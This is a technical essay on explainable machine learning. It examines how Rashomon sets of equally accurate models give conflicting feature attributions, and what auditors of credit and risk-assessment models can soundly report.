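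Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They had public criminal records and COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, but not the formula. They fitted kernel models to predict the score, not reoffending, and computed how much an accurate model of the score could rely on race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though they could still have considerable influence. The conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without access to COMPAS.

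### How ε changes the answer

The tolerance doesn't matter for exact twins, but it matters a great deal for features that are merely similar. Keep the example as it is, but let x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1. The best model now puts all its weight on x1, and the loss of the others is 0.5 + 0.2(1 − w)². Redoing the shuffling calculation gives these ranges:

| ε | ε as a share of the best loss | Weights on x1 within the set | Reliance on x1 |
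|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.78 to 1 | 3.4 to 5 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0 to 1 | 1 to 5 |

With a tolerance ε of 2%, the auditor can report that every good model relies heavily on income. With a tolerance of 40%, some of the models that count as good don't use income at all. Anyone who chooses ε after seeing such a table can choose the finding, so ε belongs on the list of settings to fix in advance.

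The size of the test set gives a rough minimum for ε. With 1,000 test applicants and an error rate of 10%, chance alone moves the measured error rate by about one percentage point. A much smaller ε excludes models that may be just as good as the best one but scored worse by chance. How much accuracy a lender should give up beyond that is a business or policy question that the data can't settle.

Anyone reporting ε also needs to specify whether it is relative or absolute. Xin and colleagues set it relative to the best score, so a tolerance of 15% is 4.5 percentage points when the best score is 0.30 and 0.3 points when it is 0.02. Others use a fixed number of percentage points of accuracy.

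Membership also depends on the loss measure and the benchmark model. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network and a random forest to solve quadratic equations. All three models would qualify if R² (the share of variance explained) had to exceed 0.95, but a limit of 0.03 on the average absolute error would exclude the random forest. Their comparison on real data used the lowest loss reached by any method as the benchmark. With that benchmark and ε = 1%, the method based on logistic regression found no qualifying models for the FICO data, although an auditor who benchmarked logistic models against each other would have found many.

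### Counting disagreement

Researchers use several numbers to describe a Rashomon set, and most of them concern predictions rather than explanations.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set. If the class is infinite, researchers usually estimate the ratio as the share of their trained models that belong to the set, so the estimate depends on how they trained them.

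Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least two models in the set give different predictions. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the provider replaced the current model with another model in the set. Suppose a lender has ten applicants and two alternatives to its current model. One alternative would reverse the decisions on applicants 3 and 7, and the other would reverse those on 7, 8 and 9. Ambiguity is 40%, because the decisions on four applicants depend on which model the lender uses. Discrepancy is 30%, because no single replacement changes more than three decisions.

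Models can have high ambiguity and still agree in most cases. Singh and Castillo built scoring rules for a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. They searched for rules that performed within 1% of the best and had small differences in error rates between demographic groups. They found 78 such models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, so ambiguity was a little over 30%. Two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over people close to the cut-off.

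Agreement could have been lower than 91%. Singh and Castillo show that it is lowest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over different people. For a large pool with an average error rate L, the minimum is about 1 − 2L(1 − L), which is 54.5% for an error rate of 35%. They suggest that their extra requirements on the models may have kept agreement high. Even so, the 78 rules varied widely in how many points they assigned to a given feature. Like the twins, these models mostly give the same answers by different formulas, and an auditor who looked only at ambiguity or discrepancy would miss that.

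### Retraining the same network a hundred times

Marc-Etienne Brunet, Ashton Anderson and Richard Zemel documented the same gap for SHAP-style explanations in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). On three risk-assessment datasets, models with very similar overall performance could give contradictory explanations for the same person. Disagreement between the models' predictions did not reliably indicate disagreement between their explanations.

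A year later Müller and colleagues isolated one cause, the random starting weights. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets, showing them the same data in the same order so that only the starting weights differed. They kept only the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. The outputs were nearly indistinguishable, with an average distance between 0.002 and 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the explanations differed widely under most combinations of explainer and measure.

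Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, asked whether other kinds of randomness in training have the same effect. They considered three:

- the starting weights
- the order in which the network sees the training data
- dropout during training, which switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting (the sampling method above does something similar to a finished network)

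They trained pools of 100 networks. In each pool they either varied one source and fixed the other two, or varied all three, as ordinary training does. They repeated this for four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes at once) and five datasets, for 8,000 networks in total. Three of the datasets were tabular: spoken letters with 617 acoustic features, handwritten digits with 64, and simulated waveforms with 21. For these they used a small network with two hidden layers. For the other two, the image collections Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), they used a 20-layer image network.

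For each pool, they built Rashomon sets at ten values of ε, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. For each set, they computed the number of networks, the ambiguity, and the overlap between explanations. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion (hide part of the input and record the change in output) and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The overlap was the share of top features that two networks had in common, where the top features were the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%. They compared explanations of an input only between networks that predicted the same class for it. None of the four methods needs random sampling, so the explanations did not have the run-to-run noise of KernelSHAP.

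On the tabular data, starting weights mattered most. Varying them spread out the accuracies. On the spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 when only dropout varied. With accuracies further apart, fewer networks came within ε of the best, so these Rashomon sets were usually the smallest. But their members' predictions differed most, and their explanations generally overlapped least. Varying the data order or dropout gave larger sets whose members had more similar predictions and explanations. When all three sources varied, the results were much like those for starting weights alone.

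A larger Rashomon set need not mean more disagreement when the sets come from different pools of networks. Within one pool, raising ε can only add networks, so ambiguity cannot fall. The size of the set is a count out of 100 trained networks and is a poor measure of how many good networks exist. Networks that start from the same weights probably end up near one another, which would make their accuracies and explanations similar. An auditor who fixes the starting weights and varies only the data order may therefore find a large set of networks with similar explanations and wrongly conclude that the explanation is stable.

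The image results were less clear-cut. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. The source of randomness made less difference to the explanations, and the overlap hardly changed with ε. Apicella and colleagues can't say why the image results differed from the tabular ones, because the two sets of experiments also used different types of network. They suggest that chance overlap is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% is about 307 values. This can't explain the average overlap, since two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are.

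The smallest tolerances were also very strict. The waveform test set has 1,000 cases, so ε = 0.001 excludes a network that makes just two more mistakes than the best one. This is less of a concern because Apicella and colleagues based their conclusions on trends over all ten tolerances.

Their check on pool size may be the most useful part for an auditor with a limited budget. They resampled their pools to see how much the share of qualifying networks would vary by chance, and the typical standard deviation was about 10 percentage points with 10 networks, 5 with 50 and 3 with 100. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, are more optimistic about small pools. In their experiments, which included fine-tuned language models, fairly small groups of models came close to the full set in choosing which predictions to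 send to a human. However, they studied predictions, and explanations may need larger pools.

### Do explanations fall into separate clusters?

If retraining changes the explanation, the explanations might vary around one typical explanation, or they might fall into a few distinct groups with nothing in between. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) introduces a procedure for telling these cases apart. Bensmail trained each type of model 1,000 times on the same training data and summarised each model by its average absolute SHAP value for every feature. A clustering algorithm then divided each type's 1,000 summaries into groups. If no division separated them well enough, they counted as a single group.

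The main experiments used logistic regression, which converts the result of a linear formula into a probability, on breast cancer data and on COMPAS. Bensmail repeated them with ten different splits of each dataset into training and test data, and every split gave two clusters. Average accuracy was 96–98% on the cancer data and 68–70% on COMPAS, and the two clusters were about equally accurate. The choice of model could still matter to a patient. For one malignant tumour, a typical model from one cluster gave a 72% probability of malignancy, while a typical model from the other gave 4%.

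Correlated features cause the split with the twins, but a split can also occur without them. Bensmail generated artificial data with uncorrelated features and a known linear rule, and several clusters still appeared.

But the runs also differed in a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training. This one, C, controls how strongly training penalises large weights, and it ranged from 0.01 to 100. With C fixed at 1, all 1,000 runs fell into a single cluster, on both the real and the artificial data. Logistic regression with a fixed penalty has only one best solution, and the software finds it without using randomness, so retraining produced the same model every time. The variation in explanations in the logistic regression experiments therefore comes from changing C, not from retraining itself.

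Bensmail accepts this but replies that real developers do change hyperparameters, refresh their data and adjust their preprocessing when they retrain. If a provider would accept any of these values of C, its procedure does not determine the explanation. This is a fair point about providers who choose settings loosely, but most choose C by testing which value predicts best, and would seldom end up at both 0.01 and 100. A provider can also remove this source of variation by writing C into its procedure. The experiments also had no accuracy cut-off, so some of the 1,000 models may not belong in a Rashomon set with a small ε.

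The evidence that the explanations form separate clusters is weaker than the evidence that they vary. As C changes, the explanation moves along a curve, and the clustering test does not reliably distinguish a curve from two groups. The test uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, and it accepts a division that scores at least 0.25. Points spread evenly along a straight line, with no gap, would pass, because they score about 0.63 when the line is cut in half.

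Bensmail's scores were higher, between 0.73 and 0.91, but how the data were prepared could explain this. The procedure subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the result to length 1. Points at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 along a line then become −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, forming two perfect clusters. Points along a gently curved line would separate almost as cleanly.

Bensmail argues that C alone cannot explain the split, because both clusters contain models with C ranging from about 0.01 to almost 100, with similar averages. This is hard to reconcile with the method. On fixed training data, each value of C gives exactly one model and so one explanation, and the explanation should change gradually with C. Dividing the explanations into two clusters should therefore put mostly low values of C in one and mostly high values in the other. Either something besides C varied between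 runs, or the recorded values of C are matched to the wrong runs.

Random forests, which average many decision trees, would be a better test because training them is random. Bensmail found two regions of explanations for them on the cancer data. But according to the description of the set-up, those runs also varied hyperparameters, including how many features each tree may consider at a split. That setting directly affects how importance spreads over similar features.

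Even without EvoXplain, there is evidence that retraining changes explanations. Müller et al. and Apicella et al. kept hyperparameters the same within each group of networks they compared, and the explanations still differed. It is not yet known whether the explanations fall into a few distinct types. This matters for what an auditor should report, because an average of two distinct types may not describe any actual model.

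### Claims about training and claims about one model

An equally accurate model that relies on something else refutes a lender's training claim only if the lender's procedure could have produced that model. The auditor should therefore test the claim by retraining with the lender's own code, data and method of choosing hyperparameters, while varying everything the lender leaves to chance. TreeFARMS and model class reliance also include models that the lender's procedure would never produce, so they suit a broader claim, such as "any good model of this kind on these data relies on income".

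Retraining can support a claim about most models, though it can't prove one about every model. If income ranks first in all 100 retrained models, then we can say with 95% confidence that it fails to rank first in less than about 3% of the models the training procedure produces. A claim about a group of features may hold even when the same claim about a single feature fails, as happened with income and its twin.

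The experiments above compare explanations with each other, not with the models they describe, so they don't show that an explanation of one deployed model is wrong. To show that the attribution (2, 0) is wrong for model A, the auditor would have to find a fault in how it describes A, for instance by changing x2 and seeing A's output change. When two networks have different top features, both explanations may be accurate, or one or both may be poor. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently inside.

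The experiments do rule out using one model's explanation for another. Müller and colleagues warn against this even when the two models perform almost identically. They note that explanations can take a lot of computation to produce, so an organisation may want to store and reuse them, which works only while the model stays the same.

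## What to report when the explanations conflict

A lender that retrains its model every quarter would like to write one explanation and keep using it. Suppose an auditor retrains the lender's model twice, gets two new models as accurate as the first, and computes attributions for the same refused applicant. All three models put her 30 points below the average applicant, but they divide the 30 points differently:

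| | Debts | Income | Postcode | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | −20 | −12 | −1 | +3 |
| First retrained model | −19 | −2 | −11 | +2 |
| Second retrained model | −17 | −7 | −5 | −1 |

Debts rank first in the attributions for all three models, but the order of income and postcode varies. The applicant's job history helps her in two models and hurts her in the third, and the auditor still has to report a finding despite these conflicts.

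### Why one ranking can't fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two models disagree about a pair of features, no ranking can have three properties at once. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. A ranking is

- faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f)
- stable if it is the same for every model
- total if it orders every pair of features, without ties

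To prove this, suppose feature j matters more than feature k in model f, and k matters more than j in model f′. In the example, j is income, k is postcode, f is the deployed model and f′ is the first retrained model. A total ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Putting j higher is unfaithful to f′, and putting k higher is unfaithful to f, so no total, stable ranking can be faithful to both.

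Under these definitions, the proof doesn't need totality, because faithfulness to both models already requires both orders. Leaving some pairs unranked therefore gets around the theorem only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, where a ranking must never contradict a model but may omit a pair. The theorem still holds under that definition, but only because totality requires every pair to be ranked.

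Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the theorem assuming only that the two conflicting models exist. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call the problem in this form "trivially impossible", because a fixed ranking cannot agree with models whose rankings differ. The theorem is therefore certain, but its practical importance depends on how often such models occur and whether anyone needs a single ranking for all of them.

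The theorem still allows an auditor to rank the features of one fixed model. A correct report that income outranks postcode in the deployed model stays correct until somebody replaces the model. The theorem restricts claims about training, such as "our procedure produces models that rely more on income than on postcode", and explanations meant to survive retraining, such as a ranking that a provider files once and reuses for later versions. Fixing the random seed helps only while the data stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed and trained on different 80% samples of the rows, the order of 45 feature pairs was still unstable, compared with 67 when only the training randomness varied.

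Changing the random seed changes the result of a SHAP audit by producing a different model, and that model does rely on different features. Their discussion of fairness audits blurs the distinction by describing a SHAP audit for a proxy for race as a coin flip whose result depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute.

For the order to be a coin flip, the data and the training procedure must also treat the two features exactly alike, which the theorem doesn't require. Some real pairs come close. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell size have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped at a rate of 48%, near the maximum of 50%. Correlation alone isn't enough. In loan data from Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and no correlated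 pair in that dataset was unstable. It's unclear how large the difference must be to keep the order stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same modest difference in effect, the order flips 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

The results about boosted trees rest on further assumptions. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so whichever of two correlated features the first tree picks may take most of the credit. Caraker and colleagues assume particular formulas for how often the trees then split on each feature. From these they derive that the favoured feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 5.3. In the boosted trees they actually trained, the favoured feature got only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees.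 Lean can check that the factor follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas describe the software. (It did expose two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions, which Caraker and colleagues then repaired.)

### How often retraining changes the order

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and computed every feature's average absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of cases. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature had the higher value. They found 52 unstable datasets, or 68% (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

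Twenty models is a small sample. A pair crosses the threshold only if at least three of them are in the minority, which happens 32% of the time if the true minority share is 10%, and 60% of the time if it is 15%. Caraker and colleagues therefore call 68% a conservative lower bound and suggest the true figure is 75–85%.

That doesn't follow, because the power figures are for a single pair, while one unstable pair out of possibly hundreds is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. A pair with a true minority share of 5%, which should not count, crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 30 such pairs that vary independently, the chance that at least one crosses it is about 90%. The survey may have missed unstable datasets with few features and wrongly counted stable datasets with many features as unstable.

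The survey also counted every correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The paper's introduction states that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that. A simulation of 10,000 loan applications comes closer to what a borrower would notice. It used 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have got a different main reason from at least one of the models. This rate depends on the simulation's setup, since five kinds of income that nearly substitute for one another make a change of main reason likely.

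### Four ways to report

For the refused applicant, the auditor could file any of these:

| Report | Debts | Income | Postcode | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −20 to −17 | −12 to −2 | −11 to −1 | −1 to +3 |
| Partial order | Above income and postcode | Below debts | Below debts | Left out |
| Average | −18.7 | −7.0 | −5.7 | +1.3 |
| Deployed model, with limits | −20 | −12 | −1 | +3 |

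**The range** gives each feature's lowest and highest attribution over all good models. Finding it takes little computation for linear models and for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023) derive a formula for both in *Partial Order in Chaos*. In both kinds of model, an attribution is a weighted sum of the model's coefficients, and the coefficients of the good models fill an ellipsoid around those of the best one.

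Take two features with variance 1 and correlation r, an outcome that depends only on x1, and an applicant at (2, 2). The best model is x1, with attributions (2, 0). Among linear models with a squared error within ε of the best, each attribution can move up or down by as much as

2 × √( ε / (1 − r²) )

With ε = 0.05, that is 0.45 for uncorrelated features and 1.03 for a correlation of r = 0.9. As r approaches 1, the range grows without limit, as it did for the exact twins. The auditor needs to fit only one model to calculate the range.

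For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and treat every average of at least m of them as a possible forest. They sort the single-tree attributions and average the m lowest to get the bottom of the range and the m highest to get the top. If four trees give −3, −1, 2 and 6, and m is 2, the range is −2 to 4. Laberge and colleagues choose m so that even a pessimistic estimate of the error stays within the tolerance. This leaves out some good forests, so the true range may be wider.

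Neural networks have no such shortcut, so the auditor has to train a sample of them. Because each additional network can only widen the range, a small sample makes the explanation look more certain than it is.

**The partial order** is what Laberge and colleagues actually recommend showing to users. It keeps only the statements on which all good models agree:

1. Check that every good model puts the applicant on the same side of the baseline. If not, report no explanation.
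2. Drop each feature that has a positive attribution in some good models and a negative one in others.
3. Put one feature above another only if its attribution is at least as large in absolute value in every good model. Leave all other pairs unordered.

The calculations are the same as for the range, plus one for each pair of features, so 105 for 15 features.

Laberge and colleagues tried this on house prices, using additive models with 15 features and a tolerance of $200 above the lowest error. Even within that tolerance, predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. All the models still agreed on enough to produce a useful diagram, in which no feature ranked above the quality of the house or its ground-floor area. The diagram left out the lack of a garage, which clearly lowered the price in the best model. However, before fitting the models,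 the team had removed one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.55. A lender that keeps its correlated features should expect its models to agree on fewer statements.

They chose the tolerance by plotting how many statements remained at each value of ε and looking for an elbow in the curve. An auditor who does the same is choosing ε after seeing part of the result, and should at least write down the rule for choosing it beforehand.

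Step 2 can hide what an auditor is looking for. In another test, Laberge and colleagues fitted models to COMPAS risk scores and compared two defendants, a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. In the best model, race contributed to the gap. With a tolerance of 2%, some models gave race a negative attribution, so it disappeared from the partial order, while age stayed at the top in every model. A reader who sees only the diagram could conclude that race played no part, even though the good models differ on its role. The report should list the dropped features with their attribution ranges.

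Caraker and colleagues propose reporting **the average**. Their procedure, DASH, trains M models with different seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values. This takes M times as much computation as training and explaining one model.

How large M must be depends on how close together the two features are. Let Δ be the gap between their average importance over all the models that the procedure could produce, and let σ be the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next. If the gap varies roughly like a normal distribution, a single model gets the order wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M, so the probability becomes Φ(−√M × Δ/σ). This is at most 5% if √M × Δ/σ is at least 1.645. Squaring gives

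M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For Δ/σ = 0.5, the formula gives 2.71 × 4 = 10.84, so the auditor needs 11 models. Using 11 models reduces the chance of a wrong order from 31% to just under 5%.

In practice nobody knows Δ/σ beforehand. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating it from five models, but such an estimate has a standard error of almost 0.5. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate could easily be 0.2, for which the formula gives 68 models, or 0.9, for which it gives 4.

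Close pairs take many models to order reliably. For the two measurements of cell size, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which calls for about 120 models. With 25, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but its pool had only 50 models. If the draws were without replacement, every draw of 50 contained the same models, so no flips were possible. For 50 models, the formula predicts a wrong order about 14% of the time.

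If two features are exactly equal in importance, training more models will not settle their order, and the report should list them as tied. Their average importance scores across real runs will almost never be exactly equal, so the auditor needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap between two features' scores by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96.

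Without such a rule, averaging can rank features without any basis. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on artificial data in which x1 and x2 played identical roles. In four of the networks, x2 received more credit than x1, and the averages across all five were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1. In the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, x1 received more. The partial order left x1 and x2 unranked relative to each other and kept only the findings that both outrank x3. Averaging and the partial order never contradict each other as long as all the averaged models are within the tolerance, because any order that every model shares also holds in their average.

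Caraker and colleagues compared averaging over models with a method that leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. On artificial data with correlated features, the order of a pair flipped 16–19% of the time with one model and 3–4% of the time with an average over 25 models. The second method had flip rates of 0.2–3.1% but ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. Caraker and colleagues say that single-model rankings and averages are the only two options, but their proof explicitly excludes methods that report intervals or sets of answers.

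**The deployed model's own explanation**, with its limits stated, takes the least work to produce and is the only one of the four reports that describes how this applicant's score came about. Caraker and colleagues provide wording for the limits, which names the correlated features, gives their flip rate, and adds that they "should be interpreted as interchangeable contributors". That would be misleading for the applicant in the example, because the features are interchangeable to the training procedure but not in the deployed model, where income lowered her score by 12 points and postcode by 1. It would be more accurate to write: "This model relied mainly on debts and income. Equally accurate models from the same procedure sometimes rely on postcode more than on income."

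The second sentence of that wording requires some retraining. To avoid this, Caraker and colleagues offer a screen that needs only one boosted-tree model and compares how often its trees split on each feature. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. Under their workflow, an auditor still treats one model's SHAP values as reliable if the screen flags nothing. Because the screen missed almost three quarters of the unstable pairs in that data, an auditor should train at least a few more models before calling the values reliable.

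### When the average describes no model in use

Bensmail objects that an averaged explanation may be a "ghost explanation", one that no trained model has. In the logistic regression runs on breast cancer data, the average of 1,000 explanations fell in a sparse region between the two clusters. The objection stands even if the clusters are an artefact, because the explanations lay along an arc and the average of points on an arc lies off it.

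The twin models are a simple example of this. At (2, 2), model A = x1 has the attributions (2, 0) and model B = x2 has (0, 2). Their average, (1, 1), is wrong for both models. For example, it gives x2 an attribution of 1, although changing x2 has no effect on model A's output.

For SHAP and integrated gradients, the average of several models' explanations is the explanation of the model that averages their outputs, as Laberge and colleagues note, because both methods are linear in the model. The average of A and B is C = (x1 + x2)/2, and its attributions are (1, 1). The lender could deploy C, and it might be an improvement. With squared error, an averaged model's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. The five neural networks had errors between 0.47 and 0.62, and the model that averaged their outputs had an error of 0.42.

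But the reply works only if the lender deploys the average, and the proposal of Caraker and colleagues leaves the deployed model unchanged. It also averages absolute values, which breaks the linearity. For example, the models 3x1 − 2x2 and −2x1 + 3x2 are as accurate as the other twin models, and their average is again C. At (2, 2) their SHAP values are (6, −4) and (−4, 6). The plain average of these values is (1, 1), which is C's explanation, but the average of their absolute values is (5, 5), which is not.

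Regulation B requires a lender's refusal notice to give factors that the lender actually scored. Caraker and colleagues suggest that if income and debt-to-income ratio are tied on average, a notice can accurately name them jointly as the main risk factors. But if the deployed model is like A and does not use the second factor, the joint notice gives the applicant a reason that played no part in the refusal, even if the notice stays the same after every retraining. A lender that deploys a single model should base its notices on that model. The average is better suited to a training claim, where it describes what the procedure does over many runs, but it should still be reported with a range, because (1, 1) could come from a hundred models like C or from fifty like A and fifty like B.

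### Making the explanation part of the model

Another approach is to train a model whose explanation is part of its computation. A simple case is an additive model, where each feature's contribution can be read directly from the model. Laberge and colleagues show that SHAP and the averaged form of integrated gradients then give the same answer for a given baseline.

In 2026 a team at the company Guide Labs did something similar for language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Before training, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections", and an automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with them. They then placed a layer of concepts between the main network and the output, so that the score of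 each possible output token is an exact sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

The remainder is whatever the concepts don't account for. The model also learned by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a natural baseline for a missing word. Using it avoids the out-of-distribution inputs that perturbation explainers usually create.

Madsen and colleagues require five things of such an explanation:

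- The concepts take part in computing the output.
- Their scores correctly predict what happens when someone changes a concept or hides a word.
- Those changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
- The label on each concept describes what it encodes.
- The concepts together account for at least a stated share of the output.

The fourth is the hardest to guarantee. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, so its label could mislead an auditor even if its contribution were numerically exact. They also stress that the guarantee covers specified questions about attributions and doesn't make the whole network understandable.

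On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less training. A cleaner test compared smaller models with and without the concept layer at matched amounts of computing, over a thousandfold range. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. It takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. For most providers, labelling the data and training a new model from scratch would be a larger burden than the lost performance, since the method works best when the constraints are present throughout training.

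Madsen and colleagues argue that their recipe also deals with conflicting explanations, because every training run shares the same concepts, baseline and additive formula. But these fix only the form of the explanation, so its content can still differ between runs. Models A and B are fully transparent and share a formula, yet they give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The additive house-price models were also interpretable by design, and they disagreed about whether the lack of a garage lowered the price of the cheapest house.

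The content of the explanations is fixed only if the training procedure has a single solution. For the twins, a penalty on squared weights ensures this without reducing accuracy. The lender could also delete the neighbourhood index and always get A, with the same accuracy. If the correlation is 0.9 instead of 1, deleting a feature can increase the loss. In the earlier example, where the outcome depends only on income, removing income raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.7, while removing the index leaves it unchanged. After the lender deletes the index, every explanation will cite income, even for any part of income's influence that comes from its correlation with the neighbourhood.

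## Inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions

The ranking theorem of Caraker and colleagues requires two models that disagree, so an auditor who studies one frozen model can ignore it. But the auditor still has to infer the model's behaviour from its attributions, for example that "this applicant's score would not move if her postcode changed". That inference can fail even when the attributions are exact, the baseline is agreed and the model's function is fully known.

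### Three models with the same attribution

Take a model with one input t, say a neighbourhood index, and an applicant at t = 2. The baseline is 0. The model could be any of these:

- valley: |t − 1|
- flat: 1
- peak: 2 − |t − 1|

The valley, flat and peak models all output 1 both at the baseline and for the applicant. With only one feature, the sum rule makes the attribution equal to the output minus the baseline output, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for each model. But if the applicant's index rises from 2 to 2.5, the valley model's output rises to 1.5, the flat model's stays at 1 and the peak model's falls to 0.5. An auditor who takes an attribution of zero to mean that the model ignores the index is therefore right only about the flat model.

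Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in some stated way near the applicant, for example that its output stays flat. The alternative is some other behaviour, for example that the output rises. The auditor sees only the attribution and then either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

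- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true.

Both are worst cases, so each takes its value from the model on which the test does worst.

Suppose the auditor rejects flatness with probability r whenever the attribution is 0. The auditor is then right about the flat model with probability 1 − r and about the valley model with probability r. Specificity therefore can't exceed 1 − r and sensitivity can't exceed r, so they add up to at most 1. An auditor can get a total of 1 without looking at the model, either by tossing a coin (0.5 for each) or by always rejecting flatness (sensitivity 1, specificity 0). The same argument applies to the valley and the peak, so the attribution doesn't show whether a higher index would help or hurt the applicant.

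### The general theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this bound for models with any number of features. Pick an applicant, a feature, a range around the applicant's value, and any two behaviours that the model might show within that range. No rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish them with sensitivity and specificity adding up to more than 1, provided that:

- the attribution method obeys the sum rule
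- the method is linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone
- the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question
- the class of models is rich enough to include functions that show the chosen behaviour inside the range and follow straight lines outside it

Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size meet the last.

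The proof constructs a model with a chosen local behaviour and a chosen attribution. Suppose we want the output to rise near t = 2 but the attribution to be −7. We set the output equal to t between 1.5 and 2.5, so the applicant, at t = 2, gets 2. An output of 9 at the baseline, t = 0, makes the attribution 2 − 9 = −7, so we draw a straight line from 9 at t = 0 down to 1.5 at t = 1.5. If the model ignores its other features, linearity ensures that they don't affect this attribution. The same construction works for any local behaviour and any attribution, so models with any two local behaviours can have the same attribution.

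The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where the attribution is the slope times the distance from the baseline and the auditor can work out the slope. It also doesn't cover yes-or-no features, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few values. It does cover additive models whose curves can bend freely, since the models in the proof are additive. An auditor who can see the whole curve for the neighbourhood index can read the answer off it, but one applicant's score isn't enough. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because the valley, flat and peak models never change by more than 1 per unit of t.

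Plain gradients do better on very local questions. At t = 2, the gradients are 1, 0 and −1 for the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough range, a gradient test for whether the output responds to a feature can reach a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. That guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes. In the credit score that levels off at an income of $60,000, the gradient for someone earning $90,000 is zero, but losing half that income would lower their score by 15 points.

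*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. The paper starts with all the models that would give this applicant this output, and keeps those that would also give this explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well its members could fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function with a known slope at one point can take almost any value a short distance away. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general.

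An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still answer a narrow question, as the gradient does for the three models. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow. A provider could therefore disclose a limit of this kind on its model, or supply an explanation that holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions.

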